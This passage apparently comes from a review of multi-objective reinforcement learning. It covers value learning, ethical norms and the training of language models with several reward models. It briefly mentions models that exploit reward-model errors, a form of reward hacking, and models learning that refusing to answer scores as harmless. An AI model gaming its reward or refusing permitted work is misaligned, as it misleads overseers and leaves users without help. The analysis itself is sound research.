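Asking 85% fewer questions therefore did much less than proportional harm, probably because the agent kept learning about the options between questions and so asked better ones. The review describes the number of questions as provably limited, but Roijers and colleagues state that their conclusions come from experiments, not theoretical bounds. GUTS also has no states, so it cannot yet plan a journey.

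### Learning values from several experts

GUTS needs a designer to define the objectives. Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*, learn the objectives as well, in two stages. In the first, the algorithm infers a separate reward function from each expert's demonstrations. It does this by training a network to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the agent's, while the agent learns to make the two indistinguishable.

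In the second stage, one person decides how to balance the experts. The agent starts with a range of possible weights and trains on their average. From time to time it shows the person two of its runs, A and B, and asks which is better. It assumes that a person with weights **w** prefers A with probability

exp(**w**·**r**(A)) / [exp(**w**·**r**(A)) + exp(**w**·**r**(B))]

where **r**(A) is the vector of total rewards in run A. Suppose the agent thinks the weights are equally likely to be (0.8, 0.2) or (0.2, 0.8), and the runs are worth (3, 1) and (1, 3). Someone with the first weights would choose the first run 77% of the time, and someone with the second weights would choose it 23% of the time. If the person does choose it, the agent becomes 77% confident in the first weights and trains on their new average, about (0.66, 0.34). It looks for pairs of runs where either answer would rule out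 many possible weights.

Peschl and colleagues tested MORAL on a small grid with six lost people and a fire. With 25 comparisons, the agent saved 5.8 people on average and spent 40 time steps at the fire extinguisher. An earlier method that learns a single reward from comparisons alone used 1,000 comparisons, saved 5.6 people and spent 12 steps at the extinguisher. MORAL had the advantage of 50 demonstrations and a ready-made reward for fighting the fire, which the earlier method could not use properly.

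Peschl and colleagues also simulated a malicious user. Two experts had demonstrated different tasks, but both avoided breaking vases. The user then always preferred whichever run broke more vases, yet the agent broke fewer as training went on. The weights cannot be negative, so if both experts' rewards discourage breaking vases, every weighted sum of them does too. This protection disappears if any reward does not penalize the harm. When they added a hand-written reward for delivering packages, which took no account of vases, agents with more weight on deliveries broke more vases.

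### Learning preferences by watching

Lu, Mannion and Mason (2023), in *Inferring Preferences from Demonstrations in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, infer a user's weights from behaviour, without asking questions. Their method, DWPI, first trains an agent that can act on any weights. It then runs this agent with many weights, records the total reward vector each time, and trains a second network to predict the weights from the rewards. To allow for users who act inefficiently, the researchers add wasted steps to three quarters of the examples.

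In a version of Deep Sea Treasure where each of the ten treasures is the best choice under some weighting, DWPI identified suitable weights every time, while two earlier methods did so 80% to 90% of the time. But a demonstration rarely determines the weights exactly. Anyone whose weight on treasure is between 0.51 and 1 makes the same trip, and DWPI estimates 0.75 for all of them. That estimate does no harm in the same sea, but it could be badly wrong in another where weights of 0.55 and 0.95 lead to different trips.

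DWPI also made a clear mistake in a game about gathering coloured items alongside another player. One demonstrator put a weight of 0.30 on red items, but DWPI estimated it as 0.07, which made this demonstrator look almost the same as one who hardly cared about red items.

The experiments on GUTS, MORAL and DWPI all used simulated users or trained agents instead of people. Deschamps and colleagues warn that people's choices can differ from their true preferences, and that this could limit user satisfaction as the algorithms improve. A commuter who speeds every morning may wish they left home earlier, but an agent that learns only from their driving will infer that they like speed. *Promptable Behaviors* (2023) describes a framework that infers weights from demonstrations, comparisons or instructions in ordinary language, so the commuter could at least correct the agent.

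### Keeping up with change

The methods above assume that the user's preferences stay the same while the agent learns them. *Steering approaches to Pareto-optimal multiobjective reinforcement learning* (Vamplew, Issabekov and colleagues, 2017) lets the user change these preferences. Its algorithm, Q-steering, shows the user a picture of the Pareto front and lets them choose a target point. The agent then switches between simpler policies so that its average reward approaches the target.

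For example, if the transport authority wants an average of (5, 5), the agent can alternate weekly between P (9, 1) and R (1, 9). If the authority later prefers (6, 4), the agent can use P in five weeks out of every eight. It does not have to learn a new policy, because it already knows P and R. Vamplew and colleagues also applied Q-steering to a home battery that stores solar power. Q-steering builds on Q-learning, so in its basic form it needs a limited number of states and actions.

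Changing the target helps only if the relevant values are already objectives. Deschamps and colleagues point out that a car designed for speed, cost and comfort could not account for a new concern about the environment. They knew of no research on reward vectors that grow over time. The 2026 algorithm MORL-FB narrows this gap because it can take on new objectives without retraining, but someone still has to notice the new concern and write a reward for it.

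Other recent methods make it easier to change the weights. *TORA* (2026) applies preferences only when the agent runs, so users can revise them without retraining it.

Some researchers go further and let the agent change its own weights. In *Learning What Matters Now* (Cao, Quan and colleagues, 2026), a network uses the agent's recent history to generate several sets of weights, and the agent adopts the set with the highest predicted score. Cao and colleagues give the example of someone queuing for food whose weight on morality falls from 0.8 to 0.3 as time runs out, so they jump the queue. In their tests, the agent did better after sudden changes than agents with fixed weights. *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation* (2026) uses a similar design, in which an outer network sets the weights for an Envelope agent.

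This adaptation differs from the kind the review asks for. Suppose the agent expects a return of 2 on morality and 8 on energy. Weights of (0.8, 0.2) give a score of 3.2 and weights of (0.3, 0.7) give 6.2, so the agent will tend to favor whichever goal is easiest to achieve. Cao and colleagues add training terms to limit sudden swings in the weights, but one of these also discourages the agent from giving weight to goals it cannot currently reach. A user who wants honesty most when it is difficult would need the agent to give it more weight in those cases.

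### Obeying norms

Researchers divide ethical agents into *bottom-up* designs that learn good behaviour from experience, *top-down* designs that follow human-written rules, and hybrids of the two. Deschamps and colleagues argue that learning a user's values is not enough for a self-driving car, because other drivers rely on it to follow the traffic rules.

*Ethical embedding* turns norms into a reward with a guarantee. Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, first express moral values as rewards alongside the agent's own goal, and then design an environment in which the agent learns to act on them. The important step is to calculate how much weight the ethical reward needs. Suppose a car has three policies:

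| Policy | Own goal | Norms |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the speed limit | 10 | −4 |
| Exceed it slightly | 9 | −1 |
| Obey it | 7 | 0 |

If the reward is the car's own goal plus w times the norms, obeying the limit scores higher than ignoring it when w is above 0.75, and higher than exceeding it slightly when w is above 2. The best policy therefore obeys the limit whenever w is above 2. An ordinary learning algorithm can train on the combined reward, and if it finds the best policy, that policy will be ethical.

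Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*, extended the method to several moral values. A later journal paper, *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, applies it to a car with the values of safety, achievement and comfort. The car's behaviour depends on how the designer ranks them. The method therefore guarantees that the car follows the designer's ranking, but the guarantee doesn't cover the choice of ranking.

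*Impact-minimising* agents try to do their task while disturbing their surroundings as little as possible. Vamplew and colleagues' method for this is called TLO, after thresholded lexicographic ordering, the kind of capped priority order that Gabor and colleagues used. It adds a second reward, in which the agent loses points at each step for moving the world further from its original condition and regains them for restoring it. A robot that moves a chair to clean under it and then puts it back ends with no penalty, but one that breaks a vase keeps its penalty because it cannot undo the damage.

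This suits harms that nobody has listed in advance, such as damage to a vase that the designer forgot. But an action with almost no impact can still be illegal, such as driving through an empty junction on a red light, and a lawful action can have a large impact, such as an ambulance crew saving a life. The experiments also covered only small problems with discrete states and actions.

### Accounting for other agents

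When several agents learn at once, the best behaviour for each depends on what the others do. Rodríguez Soto, López Sánchez and Rodríguez-Aguilar (2023) extended ethical embedding to this case with a method the review calls MAEE. They identified a class of multi-agent problems for which they guarantee that the agents learn ethical behaviour together while each pursues its own goal.

Their test problem adds the value of beneficence, or doing good to others, to a game in which agents gather resources. Suppose an agent with spare food gains 1 by keeping it and loses w for leaving a neighbour hungry. If w is above 1, sharing is better for that agent whether or not anyone else shares. Without this penalty, an agent might learn to share only when others do, and a selfish group might never change.

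MAEE meets two of the review's requirements, but Deschamps and colleagues note that its reward is very simple, with one entry for the agent's own goal and one for ethics. The ethical entry combines a penalty for breaking norms with a reward for praiseworthy acts. The reviewers point to the Ethical Smart Grid, a simulated electricity network in which several moral values can conflict, as a more demanding test.

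More recent work has improved the techniques more than the ethics. In *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a controller gives each agent its own weights at each moment, based on what that agent can observe. This lets teammates take on different roles, but a network sets the weights, not the people the agents affect. In *Bridging the Gap between Value Alignment and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and Sabater-Mir (2025) come closer to the review's concern by proposing to use these methods both to design an organisation's rules around its values and to train its members to respect them.

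### Helping users choose from a front

A user can read a Pareto front with two objectives from a single chart. With six objectives, comparing every pair takes 15 charts, and none of them shows the whole trade-off. Deschamps and colleagues identify a gap here, since most algorithms give the user the front but no help choosing from it.

One remedy is to involve the user before the front is complete. Zeng's master's thesis at Delft, *Learning a Policy from User Preferences* (2025), adapts PGMORL so that the user picks a favourite from the current policies after each round. The algorithm then searches only for policies that improve on the favourite, leaving the user with a small set of policies near the compromise they wanted. In tests with artificial users, this was faster than a non-interactive method when the user cared mainly about one objective.

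The search can also get stuck. If the transport authority first sees only S (3, 3) and picks it, a search for plans that are better for both districts can find Q (4, 4) but not P (9, 1). Zeng lets users return to older policies outside the current region, which helps if one of them leads towards P. *Conciliator Steering* requires less detailed guidance. The user ranks the objectives by priority, and in each run the algorithm looks for a policy that suits that ranking.

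Another remedy is to make the front easier to interpret. *Interpretability by Design for Efficient Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how to train policies so that small changes in their parameters produce roughly proportional changes in the objectives. An engineer can then see which adjustment would, for example, trade a little speed for comfort, and search along the front more efficiently.

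This narrows the gap for engineers more than for the public. Residents want to know how a policy will affect their street, and they may not be able to work that out from a list of objective values. In the Belgian epidemic study, a graph of infections over time showed a new wave that wasn't visible in the totals. Users probably need to see examples of each policy's behaviour as well as its position on the front.

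### Who sets the weights

With separate rewards for a passenger's comfort and a pedestrian's safety, a designer can see that the two can conflict, but not who should decide between them. Peschl and colleagues concede that technical methods alone cannot settle which values an agent should have. In MORAL, someone still has to pick the experts and the person who balances them.

The requirement to serve the user can make this problem worse. The amount of risk a car takes affects pedestrians, but they are not its users and nobody asks for their weights. An agent that learns its owner's preferences perfectly could largely disregard everyone else's interests. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026), which is about advanced AI systems in general, argues that a user's preference should not always outweigh truthfulness, safety, privacy or the protection of third parties.

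Defenders of vector rewards can reply that a single reward has the same problem and makes it harder to see. Separate objectives also let different people make different parts of the decision. A legislature could set the minimum level of pedestrian safety, and the passenger could then choose the balance of speed, cost and comfort among the policies that meet it. MORAL's result with the vases is a small example of this, because the experts' shared norm limited what the user could ask for. This is a good answer where a legitimate authority has made a decision, but an algorithm cannot supply the authority or the decision.

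### When a duty becomes a price

A weighted sum lets an agent break a rule whenever it gains enough by doing so. In Lu, Mannion and Mason's traffic test, for example, the "Always Safe" profile has a weight of 0.09 on breaking traffic rules and 0.01 on each step of the journey. If no cars were near, an agent with these weights would still step onto the road to save ten steps. Two other profiles, "Fast and Safe" and "Slow and Safe", give the rules no weight, so an agent that learned from such users would satisfy their preferences while ignoring traffic rules.

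The simplest response is to raise the penalty until breaking the rule is never worthwhile, as ethical embedding does. This works as long as the designer's model includes every situation the agent will meet. In the traffic example, a penalty of 0.09 is enough unless the detour takes more than nine steps. If roadworks later create a longer detour, the agent will start breaking the rule even though its rewards have not changed.

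Multi-objective methods can also treat a duty as a limit. In *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert distinguish between trading good behaviour against performance and requiring a minimum standard of behaviour first. TLO uses such thresholds. *Shielding*, a method for single-reward agents, goes further by blocking any action that would break a rule written in formal logic. Deschamps and colleagues suggest extending it to several objectives. The objection therefore holds against weighted sums but not against vector rewards in general.

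Setting limits takes judgement too. A car that had to avoid every risk of injury could never drive, so someone must decide how much risk is acceptable and whether the limit applies to each journey or to the average across journeys. Duties can also conflict. If an obstacle appears on a road with a solid centre line, a car that may neither cross the line nor brake sharply in front of another vehicle has no permitted action unless someone has already decided which rule it may break.

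## Vector rewards in the training of language models, from 2023

The goals for a chatbot conflict, much like those for the self-driving car. Users want full answers, but a full answer to some questions would help someone commit a crime. Developers also want answers to be accurate and brief, but a model that reasons longer often makes fewer mistakes.

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt and the text so far, and the action is the next token. The model is a stochastic policy because it outputs a probability for every possible token. The reward usually arrives once, when the answer is complete.

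### Adding the scores together

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict which answer they prefer. The language model then trains to raise the predicted score. With several reward models, for example one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, the usual practice is to fix the weights **w** and maximise

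E[**w**·**r**(x, y) − β log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x))]

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer and π₀ is the model before this training. The second term penalises the model for moving far from π₀, which makes it harder to get high scores with strange text that the reward model overrates.

Each run produces one model for one weighting and takes a lot of computation. In *Rewards-in-Context*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) used 1,477 GPU hours to train a 7-billion-parameter model on five weightings of two objectives.

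### Rewarded soups

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, train one model for each reward, all from the same starting model, and then average their parameters, the numbers inside the network:

θ(λ) = λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + …

The user can choose the shares λ after training. Two training runs therefore give a whole range of models for two objectives.

A simple example shows why averaging can work. Suppose a model has a single parameter θ, its helpfulness is −θ² and its harmlessness is −(θ − 1)². The most helpful model has θ = 0 and the most harmless has θ = 1, and each scores 0 on its own objective and −1 on the other. Averaging their parameters gives θ = 0.5, which scores −0.25 on both objectives and is the best possible model when they have equal weight. Choosing between the two original models by coin toss would average −0.5 on both. Rame and colleagues prove that a similar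 result holds approximately for rewards with this kind of curved shape when the models' parameters stay close together, which they do if training starts from the same pre-trained model.

They tested the method on summaries of news articles, with one reward model for completeness and one for factual accuracy. They measured the area between each front and an ideal point, so lower is better. The soup scored 0.367, and a series of separate runs on weighted sums scored 0.340. On Reddit posts, the soup scored slightly better, at 1.176 against 1.186. In later tests, Yang and colleagues found that separate runs consistently beat soups at balancing helpfulness with harmlessness or humour.

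### Multi-objective preference optimisation

*Direct preference optimisation* trains the language model on people's comparisons without reinforcement learning. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, extended it to several objectives and called the result MODPO. It uses comparisons on one objective, k, and reward models for the others. For each pair of answers, the loss is

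L = −log σ((d − **w**₋ₖ·Δ**r**₋ₖ)/wₖ)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. The vector Δ**r**₋ₖ is how much more reward the preferred answer gets than the rejected one on each of the other objectives. The quantity d is the preferred answer's value of β log(π/π₀) minus the rejected answer's, and it measures how much training has favoured the preferred answer. The average loss is lowest when d equals the weighted sum of the reward differences on all the objectives.

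Suppose answer A scores 1 higher than B on helpfulness and 2 lower on harmlessness. With equal weights, d should be 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5. The model learns to favour B, even though the people who compared the two for helpfulness tended to choose A.

MODPO still needs a separate model for each weighting, but training each one takes less computation than RLHF does. On a safety task, one model took 4.0 GPU-hours, compared with 13.8 for RLHF, and on a question-answering task, 9.4 compared with 34.0. Zhou and colleagues trained models at six weightings for the safety task, and the front was at least as good as RLHF's. MODPO generally did better on helpfulness. RLHF did slightly better on harmlessness, perhaps because a model that learns by trial and error easily discovers that refusing to answer is harmless.

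### Models that take the weighting as an input

Rewards-in-Context, or RiC, trains one model for every weighting and needs only ordinary supervised training. Reward models score each answer in a dataset, and RiC writes the scores into the prompt. The language model then learns to reproduce the answer from the prompt and its scores:

L = −Σ log π(yᵢ | x, r₁, r₂, …, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

As with Pareto Conditioned Networks, a user can request better scores after training. In a second training stage, the model writes new answers to requests for high scores, and RiC trains it on the answers that score well on at least one objective.

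RiC converts the user's weights into target scores. With two objectives, the target for any objective with a weight of at least 0.5 is the highest score in the data. For an objective with a weight of 0.3, the target is 60% of the way from the lowest score to the highest. RiC's Pareto fronts were better than those of soups and weighted-sum RLHF. It used 153 GPU-hours, compared with 623 for soups, and about a tenth as many as RLHF.

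Other methods build the weights into the network's parameters. According to *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), CLP feeds the weights into the model's attention layers, while HoE trains specialist modules and a router that combines them.

Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, introduced LambdaMix, which resembles a soup whose ingredients train together. It leaves the original network W₀ unchanged and adds a small *adapter* for each objective, a pair of thin matrices A and B:

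W(λ) = W₀ + c(λ₁B₁A₁ + λ₂B₂A₂)

The constant c sets the adapters' overall strength. During training, LambdaMix picks a weighting λ, mixes the adapters by λ, generates answers, and weights the answers' rewards by the same λ. The table compares this with versions that vary only the adapter mix or only the reward weights, and with a model given the weighting in its prompt. All use the same 9-billion-parameter model, and the ranges show how far the average scores move as the user changes the weights.

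| What varies with the weighting | Hypervolume | Range of helpfulness | Range of harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter mixture and reward weights (LambdaMix) | 0.874 | 1.93 | 1.98 |
| Adapter mixture only | 0.814 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Reward weights only | 0.796 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Prompt and reward weights | 0.776 | 0.30 | 0.38 |

The other three respond so weakly that moving the dial from one end to the other would barely change the average scores. LambdaMix also needed 32,000 training answers, while five models with fixed weights needed 160,000. But HoE had a higher hypervolume than LambdaMix on one of the four models tested, Olmo 3 7B.

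Giving users effective control over the trade-offs between objectives is also risky, because they can turn harmlessness down to zero. Karouzos and Aletras recommend that developers test the available settings before release and restrict them where necessary.

### Losing information by adding rewards too early

LambdaMix builds on *group relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO, a widely used algorithm for training language models. The model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and GRPO calculates an *advantage* for each answer:

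A = (r − mean of the group)/(standard deviation of the group)

A positive advantage makes the answer more likely, and a larger one increases its likelihood more. With several objectives, the usual practice is to add up each answer's rewards first and use the total as r.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding rewards together before normalising them can erase differences between them. Suppose a model writes two answers to a maths problem, and each can earn 1 for being correct and 1 for being short. If one answer earns 0, the other gets the same normalised score whether its total is 1 or 2. The GDPO method instead normalises each reward separately and then adds the results.

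| Rewards (correct, short) | Totals | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) and (1, 0) | 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| (0, 0) and (1, 1) | 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |

In the second group, the better answer achieves both goals, but GRPO reinforces it no more than the better answer in the first group, which achieves only one. The second answer's total reward is twice as large, but so is its group's standard deviation, so the difference cancels out. GDPO keeps the difference, then rescales the advantages across the whole batch so that they do not grow with the number of objectives.

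GDPO still misses some differences between answers. Suppose two answers earn (1, 0) for correctness and length, and a third earns (0, 1). Every total is 1, so GRPO learns nothing. Liu and colleagues use this case to argue that GDPO would still learn, but with equal weights it would not, because each answer's normalised scores add up to zero. The scores are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 for correctness and −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15 for length.

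Liu and colleagues trained reasoning models to solve maths problems in at most 4,000 tokens. The table gives their results on AIME, a difficult maths competition.

| Model and training | Correct | Over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, before training | 29.8% | 91.5% |
| GRPO | 23.1% | 10.8% |
| GDPO | 29.4% | 6.5% |
| 7 billion parameters, before training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
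| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, rewarding short answers only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The last row covers a problem that adjusting the weights did not solve. Keeping answers short is much easier to learn than getting them right, so the model learned it first, and accuracy suffered. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.5 hardly changed how often the larger model exceeded the limit on AIME, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. Making the length reward conditional on correctness worked better.

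Normalising each reward separately also means that the user's weights no longer set a fixed trade-off between objectives. If 8 of 16 answers earn a reward of 1, each of the eight gets a normalised score of 0.97. If only one earns it, that answer gets 3.75, so the same weight counts for almost four times as much when success is rare. This may explain why the benefit of separate normalisation varies. When Karouzos and Aletras tested LambdaMix with and without it, separate normalisation raised hypervolume for all four models on helpfulness and harmlessness, for two of four on maths problems with formatting instructions, and for neither of the two models that rewrote comments to hide personal details.

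### Changing the weights during training

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, start from the same observation that some objectives are easier to learn than others. They propose two ways to redirect training towards objectives that can still improve.

The first uses hypervolume as a training signal. After each step, the algorithm tests the model and calculates ΔHV, the amount its scores add to the hypervolume of the best results so far. It then multiplies every reward in the next step by

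0.5 + 1.5 tanh(ΔHV)

The multiplier is 0.5 if the model has made no progress and approaches 2 after a large gain. It changes the size of the next update but not the balance between objectives, because it applies to all the rewards equally. In standard GRPO it should have almost no effect, since dividing by the standard deviation cancels any common factor. The results were mixed. With an ordinary policy-gradient algorithm and weights that favoured short, clear answers, accuracy rose from 77.8% to 79.0% and average length fell from 676 to 618 tokens. With equal weights, accuracy fell from 79.8% to 78.8%.

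The second method changes the weights themselves. Let **g**ᵢ be the gradient for objective i, the direction that improves it fastest. After each step, the algorithm updates

wᵢ ← wᵢ exp(ηIᵢ), where Iᵢ = **g**ᵢ·(**g**₁ + **g**₂ + …)

and rescales the weights to add up to 1. An objective gains weight if it still has a large gradient or if improving it also helps the others. With gradients of (2, 0) and (0, 1), for which Hu and Luo's robot-training method gives the first objective a weight of only 0.2, this method does the opposite. I is 4 for the first objective and 1 for the second, and with η = 0.1 equal weights become 0.57 and 0.43.

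Lu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems with GRPO. The gradient method averaged 83.6% accuracy with 650 tokens per answer, while the most accurate run with fixed weights used 831 tokens for the same accuracy. The weight on brevity soon fell to about 0.2, and most of the weight it lost went to accuracy. The method is meant for cases where nobody has stated a preference, so the algorithm chooses the balance and people see only the result.

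### Spacing models evenly along the front

Developers who want to offer a few models with different balances usually choose evenly spaced weights. The resulting models are often unevenly spaced, because a small change in the weights can have a large effect in one part of the front and almost none in another. Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, correct for this by measuring distance along the front. Let s(w) be the length of the front between the model for weight 0 and the model for weight w. To divide the front into N equal parts, SURF chooses the weights w₀ to w_N so that

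s(wₙ)/s(1) = n/N

The function s is unknown at first, so SURF estimates it in rounds:

1. It starts with evenly spaced weights and trains a model on each for a short time.
2. It measures the distances between neighbouring models' scores and fits a smooth curve to the running total.
3. It reads off the weights that would divide the total equally, moves part of the way towards them, and continues training.

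Suppose the weights are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the gaps between neighbouring models are 1, 1, 6 and 2. The total is 10, so the three middle models should be at distances of 2.5, 5 and 7.5 from the first. All three lie in the long gap between weights 0.5 and 0.75. Linear interpolation gives new weights of about 0.52, 0.63 and 0.73.

Jiang and colleagues proved that under certain conditions the error in the estimate shrinks by a constant factor each round, down to a minimum proportional to 1/N². They then trained a small language model to summarise Reddit posts, with rewards for quality and faithfulness. SURF had a hypervolume of 4.03, compared with 3.76 for evenly spaced weights and 0.75 for a soup. The variation in the gaps, relative to their average, fell from 0.65 to 0.30.

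Whether the models are evenly spaced depends on the units of the rewards. If a developer multiplied the faithfulness score by ten, SURF would space the models almost entirely by faithfulness. The method also follows a curve, so it applies directly only to two objectives.

SURF relies on weighted sums, which Lu and colleagues criticise for missing concave parts of the front. That criticism applies less to language models, because they choose tokens at random. Jiang and colleagues prove that, with the penalty for moving away from the starting model and finitely many states and actions, every weighting has exactly one best policy, and varying the weights reaches the whole front. The proof covers all possible policies, including some that a particular network may be unable to represent. Concave parts of the front are less of a concern here, so uneven learning speeds are a better reason for changing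 the weights during training.

### A taxonomy and a call for benchmarks

The position paper *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Optimization* (Kong, Yang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes *meta-policy* methods from the usual single-policy methods, such as weighted-sum RLHF, and multi-policy methods, such as MODPO. Meta-policy methods train a few models and combine them, as soups do. Models that take preference weights as an input don't fit neatly into any of the three groups, because they cover many preferences without training separate models.

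Kong and colleagues favour meta-policy methods because they need little compute and are flexible, but concede that these methods, including their own earlier one, perform worse. They suggest training a separate network to determine how to combine the specialists for each prompt.

They also call for a common benchmark comparing methods both on objectives that compete and on objectives that tend to improve together, since averaging parameters might work for one kind and fail for the other. Their eight criteria are performance for a given preference, closeness to the Pareto front, efficiency in training, efficiency in use, stability between runs, adaptability to new preferences, ease of adding objectives, and explainability. The LambdaMix study partly meets this need by comparing many methods on the same models and prompts, but it has only two objectives per task.

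### Limits of the task or of the training

A front for language models includes only the policies that the training method makes available, so it does not show that developers must always make a model less helpful to make it safer. Rame and colleagues acknowledge that the true front is unknown and that better algorithms, data or starting models could improve on theirs.

Some later methods improved several objectives at once. With equal weights, LambdaMix scored 5.59 for helpfulness and 8.49 for harmlessness on the 9-billion-parameter model. On both objectives, it beat all ten fixed-weight models, including those trained only for helpfulness or only for harmlessness. In the GDPO experiments, GRPO shortened the 7-billion-parameter model's answers but lowered their accuracy by five points. GDPO with the conditional reward made the answers both shorter and more accurate than before training.

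Lu and colleagues found that shorter answers consistently lowered accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B, and their methods did little to prevent this. They suspect that these models had already reached their limits in earlier training or were too small to learn every objective.

Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict partly because a model can't reliably tell dangerous requests from harmless ones. Suppose 10 of 100 requests are dangerous. A model that recognises them poorly might have to refuse 30 to catch all 10, including 20 harmless ones. A better model could refuse only the 10. For those 10 the conflict remains, because no answer can both give complete instructions for a crime and be harmless. A measured Pareto front combines both kinds of conflict, so it shows what one training method achieved and can overstate how much helpfulness must be given up for safety.

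### What the reward models measure

The scores may also be wrong. Rame and colleagues and Yang and colleagues evaluated their language models with the same reward models they used for training, so a model that learned to exploit a reward model's mistakes would appear to have improved. Zhou and colleagues did the same for question answering. For safety, they also used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges and found a similar front, but they acknowledge that they did not have people judge the outputs.

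In some of the soup experiments, both reward models scored whether an answer was adequate and differed only in design and training. A front between them shows how far two imperfect measures of the same quality differ, rather than a choice between two values that a user might hold.

Scores for single answers can be hard to interpret too. Karouzos and Aletras asked LambdaMix about manipulative marketing techniques with three different sets of weights. With all the weight on harmlessness, it declined and scored 10.6 for harmlessness. With equal weights, it explained how sellers use scarcity and scored 5.8. With no weight on harmlessness, it described misleading discounts and scored 7.8. The last answer may have been less harmful than the second, or the reward model may have misjudged one of them, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which. Averaging over many prompts reduces random errors,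 but not a consistent bias. If a reward model always overrated long answers, for example, the front would exaggerate how much helpfulness a user loses by asking for brevity.

Trade-offs are easier to trust when the objectives are checked directly by a program rather than scored by a learned model. In the LambdaMix maths test, the two objectives were answering correctly and following instructions about format, length or word use, and a program could check both. As the weight on accuracy rose, the 27-billion-parameter model went from 47% correct with 98% of instructions followed to 95% correct with 75% followed, and all eleven settings were in the expected order. Better training could still improve these figures.
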